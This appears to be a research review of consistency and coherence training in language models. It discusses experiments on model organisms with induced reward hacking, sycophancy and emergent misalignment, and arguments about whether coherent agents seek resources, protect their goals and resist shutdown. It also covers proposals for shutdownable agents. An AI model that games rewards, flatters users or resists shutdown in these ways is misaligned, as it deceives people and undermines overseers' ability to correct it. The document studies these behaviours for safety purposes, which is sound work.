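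The descriptions have to be specific for this to work. "I try to be helpful" is compatible with almost any behaviour, whereas "I would refuse to write this email" can be proved wrong. Pres and colleagues also warn against relying on people to judge explanations, because people tend to accept reasons that merely sound plausible. An overseer can compare a description only with behaviour that can be observed safely. A model may correctly predict what it will do with a simulated bank account but be wrong about a real one.

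## What consistency training does to a model that already misbehaves

Consistency training usually takes a model's own behaviour as its target, so its effects should depend on how the model already behaves. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, David Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute applied this training to models that already misbehaved. Some faults usually became rarer, but sycophancy decreased in only a quarter of the runs.

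### Four faults and seven methods

Africa and Mani ran a three-phase experiment on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a specific fault so they can study it.

1. Fine-tune an ordinary model on examples that induce a fault.
2. Have the faulty model answer new prompts, and use a consistency method to turn its answers into training data.
3. Fine-tune the faulty model on this data, and check whether the fault has become more or less common since the first phase.

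For example, after the first phase, Llama 3.1 8B cheated about 76% of the time on tests of reward hacking. It then wrote three answers to each of 500 new prompts. For each prompt, the researchers kept the answer with the highest average log-probability per token under that same model. They fine-tuned the model on those 500 answers and tested it again.

They induced four faults:

- **Reward hacking:** The model scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, it writes a program that only works on the known test cases, or picks the most lenient grader.
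- **Emergent misalignment:** The model misbehaves broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Here the examples were risky financial advice, and the test included unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.
- **Spurious correlation:** The model relies on an accidental pattern. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambience were always positive and the others always negative.
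- **Sycophancy:** The training data was about 20 problems on greatest common divisors in which the user's answer was correct and the model confirmed it. The models then often confirmed wrong answers too.

Five of the seven consistency methods produce written answers for the model to train on:

- **Self-confidence:** Keep the most probable of three answers.
- **Diverse decoding:** Generate three answers by different procedures, and let a separate ranking model choose one.
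- **Multi-view consistency:** Ask for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and an answer in a structured data format. Keep the plain answer if it agrees with at least one of the others.
- **Self-refinement:** Have the model improve its own draft.
- **Self-rewarding:** Have the model score its answer from 0 to 5, and attach the score to the answer.

The other two methods match a model's answers or activations between prompts with and without a cue.

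Africa and Mani used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They repeated the training of the five smaller models with different random seeds, for a total of 108 model organisms, or 27 per fault. They count 602 runs of consistency training, but their results by fault cover 682. The total probably includes 80 runs for the two matching methods together, while the tables contain 80 for each.

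### Which faults became rarer

The size of the changes varied greatly between runs, so Africa and Mani mainly report how often a fault became less common.

| Fault | Average rate before | Runs | Runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 76% | 175 | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 174 | 25% |

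The two matching methods had some of the largest effects. The next table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, and the share of runs in which the fault decreased.

| Fault | Matching activations | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
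| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

The rise in sycophancy was statistically significant when models were trained to match activations, but not when they were trained to match answers. The tests treat every run as independent, which overstates the certainty. The 174 sycophancy runs started from only 27 model organisms, so a peculiarity of one organism could affect several runs.

The large falls in reward hacking may also partly reflect damage to the models, since a model that can no longer write a working program may also be unable to write one that cheats. One table gives average accuracy on the MMLU exam as 28% after matching activations and 26% after matching answers. Guessing would give 25%, and the average after the other five methods was about 52%. But a second table, which groups the same runs of those five methods by model, gives averages of only 25% to 42%, so the exam figures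 cannot all be right. Irpan and colleagues saw no such collapse when they used the two matching methods on ordinary models.

### Whether selecting answers causes the change

Some of the methods generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani proved a condition under which this can make a fault more common. If higher-scoring answers are never less likely to show the fault, the highest-scoring of k answers is at least as likely to show it as a single random answer, and increasing k never lowers that probability. If higher-scoring answers are never more likely to show the fault, the highest-scoring of k answers is at most as likely to show it as a random one, and increasing k never raises that probability.

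Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low one. If 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic, a random answer is sycophantic 50% of the time. If the highest-scoring of three answers is selected, it comes from the high-scoring half with probability 7/8, so it is sycophantic with probability 7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 40% = 57.5%. With 16 answers, the probability is almost 60%. If half the answers in each group were sycophantic, selection would not change the rate of sycophancy.

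In most of the experiments' curves, the fault rate varied by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. For example, the rate of reward hacking in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ranged from 47% to 56% with scores from diverse decoding, so selecting among those answers could change the rate in the training data by at most about 9 points. Yet reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points in the two 70B models.

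One exception was reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where higher-scoring answers were less likely to be hacks. The proposition then predicts that selection will reduce the rate of reward hacking, and the rate did fall by about 15 points. But it varied only from about 86% to 93% across scores, so selection could explain at most half of the fall. An appendix describes the lower rate at higher scores as evidence that hacking would increase, which is the opposite of what the proposition predicts.

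Africa and Mani also varied the number of answers to choose from, using Llama 3.1 8B with induced reward hacking. The table shows the change in reward hacking, in percent.

| Method | 1 answer | 2 answers | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −17.1 | −12.2 | −19.5 | −17.0 | −9.8 |
| Diverse decoding | −14.6 | +9.8 | +4.9 | −7.3 | −9.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −22.0 | −11.9 | −7.3 | 0.0 | −7.3 |

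Two of the three methods worked best with only one answer, and the third came close to its best result that way. Since one answer leaves nothing to select, this suggests that selection was not the main cause. The sizes of the changes are uncertain, though, because the starting rate of reward hacking is 23% in this part of the paper and about 76% elsewhere.

#### Training on plain answers

As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned four of the smaller models on one answer per prompt, which the model wrote by choosing the most likely token at every step. They did not score or select these answers. The table compares the average changes, in percentage points, with those from the five methods that produce written answers.

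| Fault | Plain answers | Five consistency methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −9.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | +4.2 |

Most of the average reduction in reward hacking therefore seems to come from training a model on its own answers, whether or not anyone selects them. Africa and Mani attribute it to a shift in the training distribution, meaning that the training answers differ overall from those the model would normally write. In another experiment, they replaced half of the training answers with a different model's. Reward hacking fell further when the replacements came from an 8B Llama model, but hardly fell at all when they came from the more capable Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

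This explanation is incomplete. Africa and Mani define the shift as the average divergence between the training answers and the model's usual answers. If the model writes one answer at random and the developer keeps it, the divergence should be small, yet the self-confidence method substantially reduced reward hacking with a single answer. They acknowledge that they can't fully explain what causes the effect.

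How answers are selected may still matter for sycophancy. Average sycophancy barely changed after training on plain answers, but it rose by 4 to 8 points with four of the five consistency methods and fell by 1.7 points with the fifth, diverse decoding. When a separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, selected the answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 1.5 points and decreased in only two of 20 runs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers the same procedure of returning the highest-reward answer out of several.

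But the evidence from the control is weak. When Africa and Mani compared matching runs, only multi-view consistency produced significantly more sycophancy than training on plain answers. Sycophancy decreased in 30% of the control runs, only slightly more than the 25% across all the methods. The control also differed from several of the other methods, which sampled the model's answers at random.

### Brittle and stable faults

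Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to weaken brittle faults, which change or disappear when the prompt or sampling procedure changes, and to strengthen stable faults, which persist.

A method that rewards agreement reinforces a model's most common answer, which can be honest even if the model usually misbehaves. Suppose a model cheats 76% of the time, in four different ways that are each 19% likely, and gives the same honest answer the other 24% of the time. The method will favour the honest answer because it is more common than any single way of cheating. But if a model flatters the user 76% of the time in almost the same words, the method will reinforce the flattery.

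Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Rewarding models for giving their own most common answer tended to reinforce whichever behaviour was already dominant. It strengthened refusals, which often use stock phrases, more than harmful answers, which vary more.

To test whether reward hacking is more varied than sycophancy, Africa and Mani compared the training answers that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 70B Instruct produced for the same prompts. The two models' answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the hacks took many forms, such as repeating the same question to inflate a count or guessing the test cases.

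This is limited support for the hypothesis. The reward hacking tasks included programming and open-ended writing, while the sycophancy prompts were all about greatest common divisors, so even honest answers would probably have varied more on the reward hacking tasks. The comparison was also between two models, but the hypothesis is about how consistent one model's behaviour is across prompts. Emergent misalignment fits the hypothesis poorly, because Africa and Mani define it as coherent, goal-directed misbehaviour, yet it decreased more often than any other fault. If agreement strengthens stable faults, training a sycophantic model on its own most likely answers should have made it more sycophantic, but average sycophancy in the control did not rise.

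A further analysis of emergent misalignment suggests that the worst behaviour may be harder to remove. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted human values. When Africa and Mani counted answers below 40 as misaligned, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 6.7 percentage points. When they counted only answers below 20, it fell by 1.6. Part of this difference is automatic, because the answers below 40 include those below 20.

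### Differences between models

The average rise in sycophancy may come mainly from one model. With the five methods that produce written answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only learned to predict text. It fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version, which has also learned to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects against the rise. They add that developers increasingly fine-tune base models, and may apply consistency training before instruction tuning.

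The average rise across all five smaller models was 4.2 points, which implies that the other three averaged less than one point. Those three include Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, which were apparently also base models. If so, the 19.8-point rise may have more to do with that particular Llama model than with base models in general.

The effect also seems to depend on model size. In the 70B models, emergent misalignment decreased in all ten runs, by 22 points on average, but reward hacking did not decrease in any. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may cheat more coherently, which would make reward hacking a stable fault in them. If so, developers could not assume that a fault that is brittle in a small model will also be brittle in a large one. But the 70B results come from only ten runs per fault, each with a single random seed, and none used the matching methods.

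All the faults were artificial. Sycophancy that a model learned from about 20 arithmetic examples may not respond to training in the same way as sycophancy that developed over millions of human ratings.

### Why the same methods help ordinary models

Irpan and colleagues found that training ordinary models to match answers or activations reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the different result in the model organisms to the models' starting behaviour. An ordinary model usually answers well when the prompt contains no cue, so the training extends that good behaviour to prompts with one. The model organisms were already sycophantic, so their own answers often contained the fault and the training reinforced it.

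This is plausible for methods that train a model on its own replies to users' claims, but less so for the matching methods. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, while in the other prompt the user suggests 14 and asks if that is right. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so a model that matches its answer to that prompt should work out the correct answer, 7. The two prompts also end in different words, so there is little shared text on which to compare activations. And even if the model were equally sycophantic on both prompts, matching them would leave the fault unchanged, not raise it by 19 points. Damage to the models' abilities might explain some of the rise, since the judge had to classify every reply as either agreeing with the user or correcting them.

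The methods may also differ from the originals. The appendix defines matching answers as matching the model's predictions over the end of the two prompts, but Chua and colleagues trained models on complete written answers.

Gautam, Africa and colleagues provide better evidence that the starting behaviour matters. They used models that had learned harmful behaviour from training data accompanied by a special instruction. The models mostly behaved well without the instruction, but could return to the harmful behaviour when given it or a close paraphrase. Training them to give their ordinary answers even when the instruction was present reduced the harmful behaviour to nearly zero, and most of the benefit extended to paraphrases. These models already had a fault, but the training could copy their good behaviour on prompts without the instruction.

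A later paper, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), also found less sycophancy after consistency training, in ordinary models. The model writes its own replies to prompts with a cue, and its predictions on the same prompts without the cue guide the training. This method reduced the sycophancy rate from 15.4% to 8.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers reduced it to 11.2%. The fine-tuning also lowered the score on a mathematics test by 28 points, a drop the new method largely avoided. So consistency training can damage a model's abilities even when the model starts without an induced fault.

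*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) is the closest follow-up to Africa and Mani's work, but it is not a replication because it used ordinary models. It compared four methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and all four made the models less likely to follow the kind of cue used in training. Fine-tuning each model on its own answers, without any cues, reduced cue following in Gemma by two thirds as much as matching answers did, but increased it in Llama. This supports Africa and Mani's view that training a model on its own answers can change its behaviour without explicit pressure for consistency.

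Gupta and colleagues also found that the training weakened the mechanism behind the fault without removing it. They had identified a small group of attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) through which a cue influences the answer. After consistency training, resetting these heads to the values they had without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had not learned to favor the correct ones.

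### Testing after training

Africa and Mani recommend that developers reduce stable faults such as sycophancy before using consistency training. They advise developers not to assume that selecting from more answers is safer, and to search for dangerous behaviour after the training as well as before, especially in a model of a different size. They also warn that someone could deliberately use consistency training to entrench a fault, though they consider this risk modest because that person would first have to induce the fault.

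Tests after training need to cover more than the original fault. On a separate benchmark of harmful requests, where higher scores mean more harmful answers, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. An appendix mistakenly treats this as an improvement in safety.

None of the experiments involved a model that deceives people to pursue a goal. Africa and Mani expect such deception to be coherent, so their hypothesis implies that consistency training could strengthen it.

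## Whether enforcing coherence strengthens the pursuit of goals

According to an older argument in AI safety, capable agents will become coherent, and coherent agents pursue goals in harmful ways. If this is right, training even a well-behaved model to satisfy the axioms may make it more dangerous.

### From exploitable agents to dangerous goals

The AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky are closely associated with this argument, which runs roughly as follows.

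1. An agent that violates the axioms is open to a Dutch book or a money pump.
2. A highly capable agent will correct any such weakness that people could find, since it could find the weakness too.
3. The agent will therefore satisfy the axioms. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it will choose as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. An agent that maximises expected utility will gather resources and protect its goals from change, because both help with almost any goal.
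5. If its goals differ even slightly from what people want, the result could be a catastrophe.

Some philosophers reject the third step because they think no theorem shows that an agent must have complete preferences. But the longest-running dispute is about the fourth step, from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals.

### Why any behaviour maximises some utility function

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that the fourth step doesn't follow, because, as Yamin and colleagues also note, some utility function fits any behaviour at all. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is the agent's next action, the function is:

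U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a robot twitches to the left and then always twitches the opposite way from last time. After two twitches, the possible totals are:

| Twitches | First | Second | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot perfectly maximises this utility function by twitching left and then right. Yet it has no goal in the ordinary sense, and we have no reason to expect it to gather resources. The same is true of an agent that always chooses the action whose name comes first in the alphabet. Nobody can exploit either agent, because neither has preferences that a trade could frustrate.

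An agent can still use the theorem to decide how to act if it already has probabilities and a complete, consistent ranking of outcomes. But if each outcome is an entire history of the world, and the world is deterministic, the axioms require only that the ranking be transitive. An observer can always produce such a ranking by putting the history the agent chose above the ones it didn't. The axioms require more when outcomes are snapshots of the world at one time, such as who owns what on Friday. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be limited to snapshots.

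Shah also disputes the last step of the argument, that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. A function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others might wrongly give 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, and that error wouldn't be catastrophic. Small errors are dangerous when they concern a broad concept that the agent pursues, such as what makes people happy, but calling them dangerous for that reason already assumes the agent has goals.

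Shah answers the objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent by arguing that a system could predict the world accurately and know how to change it without ever using this knowledge to choose its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would want to build such a system, but then the case for expecting dangerous goals depends on what people build and not on the theorems. Shah makes an exception for an agent that contains an explicit utility function and maximises it, because such a function has to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour.

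### The pressure on an agent that already has some goals

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace accepts that one can find a utility function for any behaviour, but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. Grace points out that becoming coherent could make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without making any impossible. Grace also argues that coherence depends on an agent's internal preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour.

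Suppose an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 for less access than the $5 membership gave. An observer could explain the purchases by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing to offers. But the mechanisms behind its choices may favour good memberships and saving money, and weigh the two differently in each comparison. In that case, the assistant is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

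Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off.

In another example, an agent is indifferent between one red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. A trader could sell the agent a red ball for fifteen blue ones, buy it back for ten, and repeat. Grace expects the agent to settle on a price in between, such as twelve. It could also become coherent by acquiring a taste for one exact sequence of trades, though that would be a much stranger change. With a fixed price, the agent keeps nearly the same aims and pursues them with less waste, which is why Grace thinks coherence usually strengthens goals.

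Pressure on an agent to change can come from the agent itself, its makers or competition. An agent that values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days is coherent, so it has no internal reason to change. But an owner who would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball has a reason to change it, because it will pay up to $15 on Tuesdays.

Grace doesn't know how strong these pressures are. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still violate the independence axiom in Allais's choices, although engineers may change a machine much faster than evolution changes a species.

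In the comments on Grace's post, Shah largely agreed. Shah thinks the argument works if an agent already cares about fairly simple things, but rejects the inference from intelligence alone to having goals. Grace then distinguished weakly having goals, which means sometimes having some drive towards an outcome, from strongly having goals, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. The two agreed that coherence gives an agent that weakly has goals a reason to have them strongly, and that the step from being intelligent to weakly having goals needs other support. Shah questioned whether GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, cared about anything.

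The researcher Richard Ngo had a different objection, that nobody can yet say what it means for a real agent to be internally coherent. He compared expected utility to health points, the number in many video games that falls with each injury until a character dies at zero. Health points are related to health, and someone could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn little about livers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem showing how to use health points to decide which patients to treat first would still be valuable. Ngo agreed, but thought that using utilities to reason about the design of an AI system is like using health points to design a liver.

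### What a penalty puts pressure on

Training with a penalty for axiom violations can do much of what Grace's argument requires the model to do itself. The model doesn't have to notice its own inconsistency or have a reason to correct it, because training changes the model anyway. The penalty also applies to a model with no goals, so the agreement between Grace and Shah doesn't settle what such training would do.

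The effect depends on what the developer counts as the same option. Suppose a model chooses tea over coffee in one conversation, coffee over juice in another, and juice over tea in a third. These choices form a cycle if tea counts as the same option in every conversation. If "tea in the first conversation" and "tea in the third conversation" are separate options, there is no cycle and the penalty is zero. Shah's utility function takes this to the extreme by treating every history as a separate outcome. A developer who wants a useful penalty has to treat some of those outcomes as equivalent, and that choice determines what the model must become consistent about.

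No experiment has compared how different penalties affect goals, so anyone who wants to compare them has to reason from how the losses work.

An agent can have coherent probabilities without preferring anything, so a Dutch-book penalty on forecasts should mostly make the model's reported probabilities more consistent. The penalty could help an agent that already has goals pursue them, since more accurate beliefs lead to better plans. But in Paleka and colleagues' experiments, correcting forecasts for coherence did not reliably make them more accurate, so this effect may also be small.

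Invariance to wording doesn't require a ranking of outcomes either, though it can spread a goal from one context to others. Suppose an agent tries to keep its access to a server when the prompt calls it an autonomous operator, but gives up the access when the prompt calls it an assistant. Training it to behave under both descriptions as it does under "assistant" would remove the tendency, while training it to behave as it does under "autonomous operator" would extend the tendency to both. The loss has the same form in either case, so the result depends heavily on the agent's starting behaviour, as it did with the stable faults in Africa and Mani's experiments.

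Penalties for inconsistent trades between outcomes are the most likely to build goals. Suppose a coding agent will use up to an hour of computing time to avoid deleting a user's file in one task, but only up to five minutes to save an equally important file in another. If the developer counts these as the same trade, the agent must settle on one exchange rate between computing time and files to avoid the penalty. It may then apply that rate in new tasks, though the penalty doesn't determine what the rate is. Expected-utility penalties would also require it to keep the same rate when the outcomes are uncertain. An agent with stable exchange rates across many situations is close to Grace's description of an agent that strongly has goals.

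How much enforcing coherence strengthens the pursuit of goals should depend on the options the model is trained to choose between. A model that learns consistent preferences between coffee and tea has little reason to become more ambitious. The concern is greater if the options affect how much money the model controls or whether it keeps running, and if the training covers its actions over long tasks. Even then, a model might learn only to give consistent answers to hypothetical questions. Zhou and Ackerman found that preferences fitted to such answers did not predict how well models worked.

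These categories overlap in practice. Suppose a developer asks a model in twenty different wordings whether it would rather be switched off or lose a user's data, and trains it to give the same answer each time. The loss penalizes inconsistency across wordings, but the training also makes the model's preference firmer.

### Looking for concentrated aims in a simulated taxi

One way to test for goal-directedness is to check whether a simple utility function fits an agent's behaviour. In 2024, researchers tried this on Taxi, a small simulation in which a program picks up and delivers passengers.

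They used reinforcement learning to train 100 policies, which are rules that give an action for each situation. For 50 of them, every possible move had its own random reward. For the other 50, only final states had random rewards, so these policies had a few end points to aim for. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups, to recognise which rewards had produced a policy. Their score was the odds that the policy came from the group with end-point rewards:

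score = p / (1 − p)

If the classifier gives a policy an 80% probability of belonging to that group, the score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A score of 1 means the classifier gives a probability of 50%.

The classifiers separated the two groups well, given suitable settings and enough attempts. The researchers then tested them on policies trained with the simulation's normal rewards, which are 20 points for a correct delivery, minus 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and minus 1 for any other step. They also altered 70 to 80 actions in some of these policies, so that the taxi got stuck driving in loops. The altered policies scored lower, as expected.

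The score was less reliable outside the conditions the classifiers were trained on. The policies in the two original groups had each trained for 1,000 rounds. When the researchers scored taxi programs at different stages of normal training, the score began to fall after about 10,000 rounds, although there is no obvious reason for a program to become less directed with more practice. The method also failed on balancing a pole on a cart, where the position varies continuously, so the program is almost never in exactly the same state twice.

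The score measures how concentrated a policy's aims are. Although presented as a measure of coherence, it doesn't check any axioms, so it can't show whether coherent agents are more goal-directed. It could still be useful for comparing a policy before and after training with a penalty for violating the axioms.

### Random and systematic errors

If capable models naturally became coherent pursuers of goals, their failures should become more systematic as they improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by having models attempt the same task many times. An agent that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, whereas a confused one should fail differently. They split the error into two parts:

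error = bias² + variance

The first part, the squared bias, is the error of the model's average answer. The variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. The table gives an example using squared errors for a question with four options, where A is correct.

| Model's answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
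| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| A 60% of the time, the rest spread evenly | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". This is different from violating the axioms. A model that always answers B can be perfectly coherent, and all its errors are systematic. The share can also rise as a model gets better, since the model that always answers B has a share of zero but makes more errors than either of the others.

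The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge exams, questions about AI safety, and repairs to real software. For the repairs, the experiments recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. The main results used a logarithmic measure of error, and squared errors gave similar results.

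In every setting, the random share of the error grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because models reason for longer on harder questions. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts had a clearly larger random share, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

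Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the random share of their errors fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, variance came to account for most of their error, even though their only task was to imitate an algorithm that pursues one objective.

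Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are useful evidence against assuming that more capable models are automatically more consistent. But the models they tested are well behind today's strongest, and the tasks had correct answers and gave the models little opportunity to pursue goals of their own. The measure could also miss a consistent aim behind varied actions. An agent that always hides its mistakes, each time by breaking a different part of a program, would fail different tests on each attempt, so much of its error would count as random.

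The split matters for consistency training because the training acts mainly on the random part. If a model answers B 60% of the time and the correct A 40% of the time, its squared error is 1.2, of which 0.48 comes from variance. Training it towards its most common answer would make it always choose B, which raises the error to 2.0, all of it systematic. If A had been the more common answer, the same training would have removed the error. Such training may therefore make a model less safe if its bad tendencies previously appeared only at random.

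### Training on many different tasks

Goals could also develop through training that has nothing to do with the axioms. If a developer divides 1,000 rounds of reinforcement learning equally among 50 tasks, a trick that works on only one task can be reinforced in at most 20 rounds, while the strategy "work out what earns reward here, then do it" can be reinforced in all 1,000. The general strategy's advantage grows as the tasks become more varied.

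A toy mathematical model called *Physics of RL* makes this idea more precise. It compares reasoning about how to get reward with behaviour that earns reward without any such reasoning. In the model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training is varied enough, even when it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. This means that if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the variety needed for it to dominate is multiplied by a roughly fixed factor.

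Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a general framework for such questions, trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

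A strategy can be general without being a goal. One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also helps in many environments and is not reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an AI system that seeks whatever makes training favour it from one that does so only as a means to some long-term goal of its own. Both have a single goal that applies everywhere, which may help the goal to spread. But the system with a long-term goal needs extra reasoning about when to stop doing what training favours, and that reasoning may weaken if training never uses it.

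A coherence penalty that covers many subjects is also a form of varied training, so it should favour whatever satisfies it everywhere. For preferences, that might be a single ranking of outcomes that the model applies to every choice. It might equally be a shortcut that involves no goal, as when some of Dragonevskiy's models learned to give every claim a probability of about 50%. Variety alone doesn't determine which of these a model will learn. A task loss that punishes the shortcut makes the ranking more likely, so the same task loss that keeps a preference penalty useful may also increase the penalty's effect on goals.

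### Whether to unify models early

These questions came up in a 2026 online discussion that began with a post titled *llm coherentization as an obvious low hanging fruit to try*. The post proposes an extra round of fine-tuning to make either the model's outputs or its activations match on equivalent prompts, such as "Alice and Bob are talking together" and "Bob and Alice are talking together".

According to the post, a language model at present resembles a pile of masks, each of which appears in a particular kind of conversation. If a future model could reflect on its values and unify them in a way that proves fatal to people, it would be better for the unification to happen gradually. The post's main argument for unifying models now is that developers could see signs of trouble while the models are still weak enough to correct. The post also says that a unified model would probably be more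 predictable.

A reply disagrees about deployed systems, arguing that future AI systems will be dangerous largely because they are coherent, so the training would bring forward both the danger and the chance to study it. The reply therefore supports using the method to build model organisms for research, but opposes using it to fix problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) in products that people use.

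Whether training models to be coherent adds risk depends largely on whether they will become unified anyway. If they will, delaying that only means that developers first see the results in more powerful systems. If models would otherwise stay fragmented, the training would create a risk that developers could have avoided. The evidence is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fit a utility function better, which suggests that models will become unified, but Hägele and colleagues found that a large share of models' errors on hard tasks is random, which suggests that they may not.

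The case for unifying models early also assumes that signs of trouble would be visible. A model with one bad tendency may be easier to diagnose than one with many different personas, but if consistency training also makes its false statements agree with each other, questioning it for contradictions will reveal less.

Another commenter doubted that the method would change the behaviour that matters for safety, and thought it might only make the model's surface answers more consistent. The commenter suggested training a small open model to have similar activations on paraphrased prompts, then testing whether it had become harder to jailbreak without any training on jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues' results suggest that training against one fault can also affect another, for better or worse. In one case the other fault was reduced, and in a different case it became much worse.

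The reply's objection applies less to the post's own proposal than to penalties on trades between outcomes. Training a model to respond the same way to "Alice and Bob" and "Bob and Alice" puts little pressure on it to rank states of the world. A developer could test this by training copies of one small agent with a paraphrase penalty, a Dutch-book penalty or a preference penalty, and another copy with the task loss alone. The developer could then compare how persistently each copy pursues the same outcome in new situations, especially when a person tries to stop it.

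## Leaving an axiom out on purpose: incomplete preferences and shutdown

A developer who trains for coherence does not have to enforce every axiom. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training AI agents to violate completeness by leaving some pairs of options unranked. The aim is to keep the agents from resisting shutdown.

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, since it can usually achieve more by running for longer. A developer could try to make the agent indifferent about when it shuts down. But two theorems, one by Nate Soares and colleagues and one by Thornley, imply that an agent with complete preferences will rarely be indifferent. Suppose an agent will make five paperclips whether it shuts down today or tomorrow, and is indifferent between the two. If it then finds a way to make a sixth tomorrow, the options are no longer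 equal in value, so it will prefer the later shutdown and may resist the earlier one.

### Preferential gaps

An agent can lack a preference between two options and still lack one after one of them is slightly improved. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. In an example adapted from Thornley, a customer sometimes picks pistachio ice cream over mint and sometimes mint over pistachio. The customer still does this after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, despite always choosing mint with chips over plain mint. A customer who was indifferent between pistachio and plain mint would always choose mint with chips over pistachio.

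We can therefore test for a gap by slightly improving one of the options, as with the extra $100 for the person torn between two careers. No utility function can represent a gap. Pistachio would need the same value as both plain mint and mint with chips, but mint with chips must have a higher value than plain mint.

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random, in any proportions. This makes preferential gaps easy to measure and train, although a model that chooses at random out of confusion also counts as lacking a preference. The definition also conflicts with some consistency training, because training a model to make the same choice every time would remove its gaps.

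### From gaps to accepting shutdown

Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible history of the agent up to its shutdown. If a POST-agent that wants paperclips will be shut down on Friday, it prefers making six to making five. But it has no preference between making five before shutting down on Friday and making a million before shutting down on Saturday.

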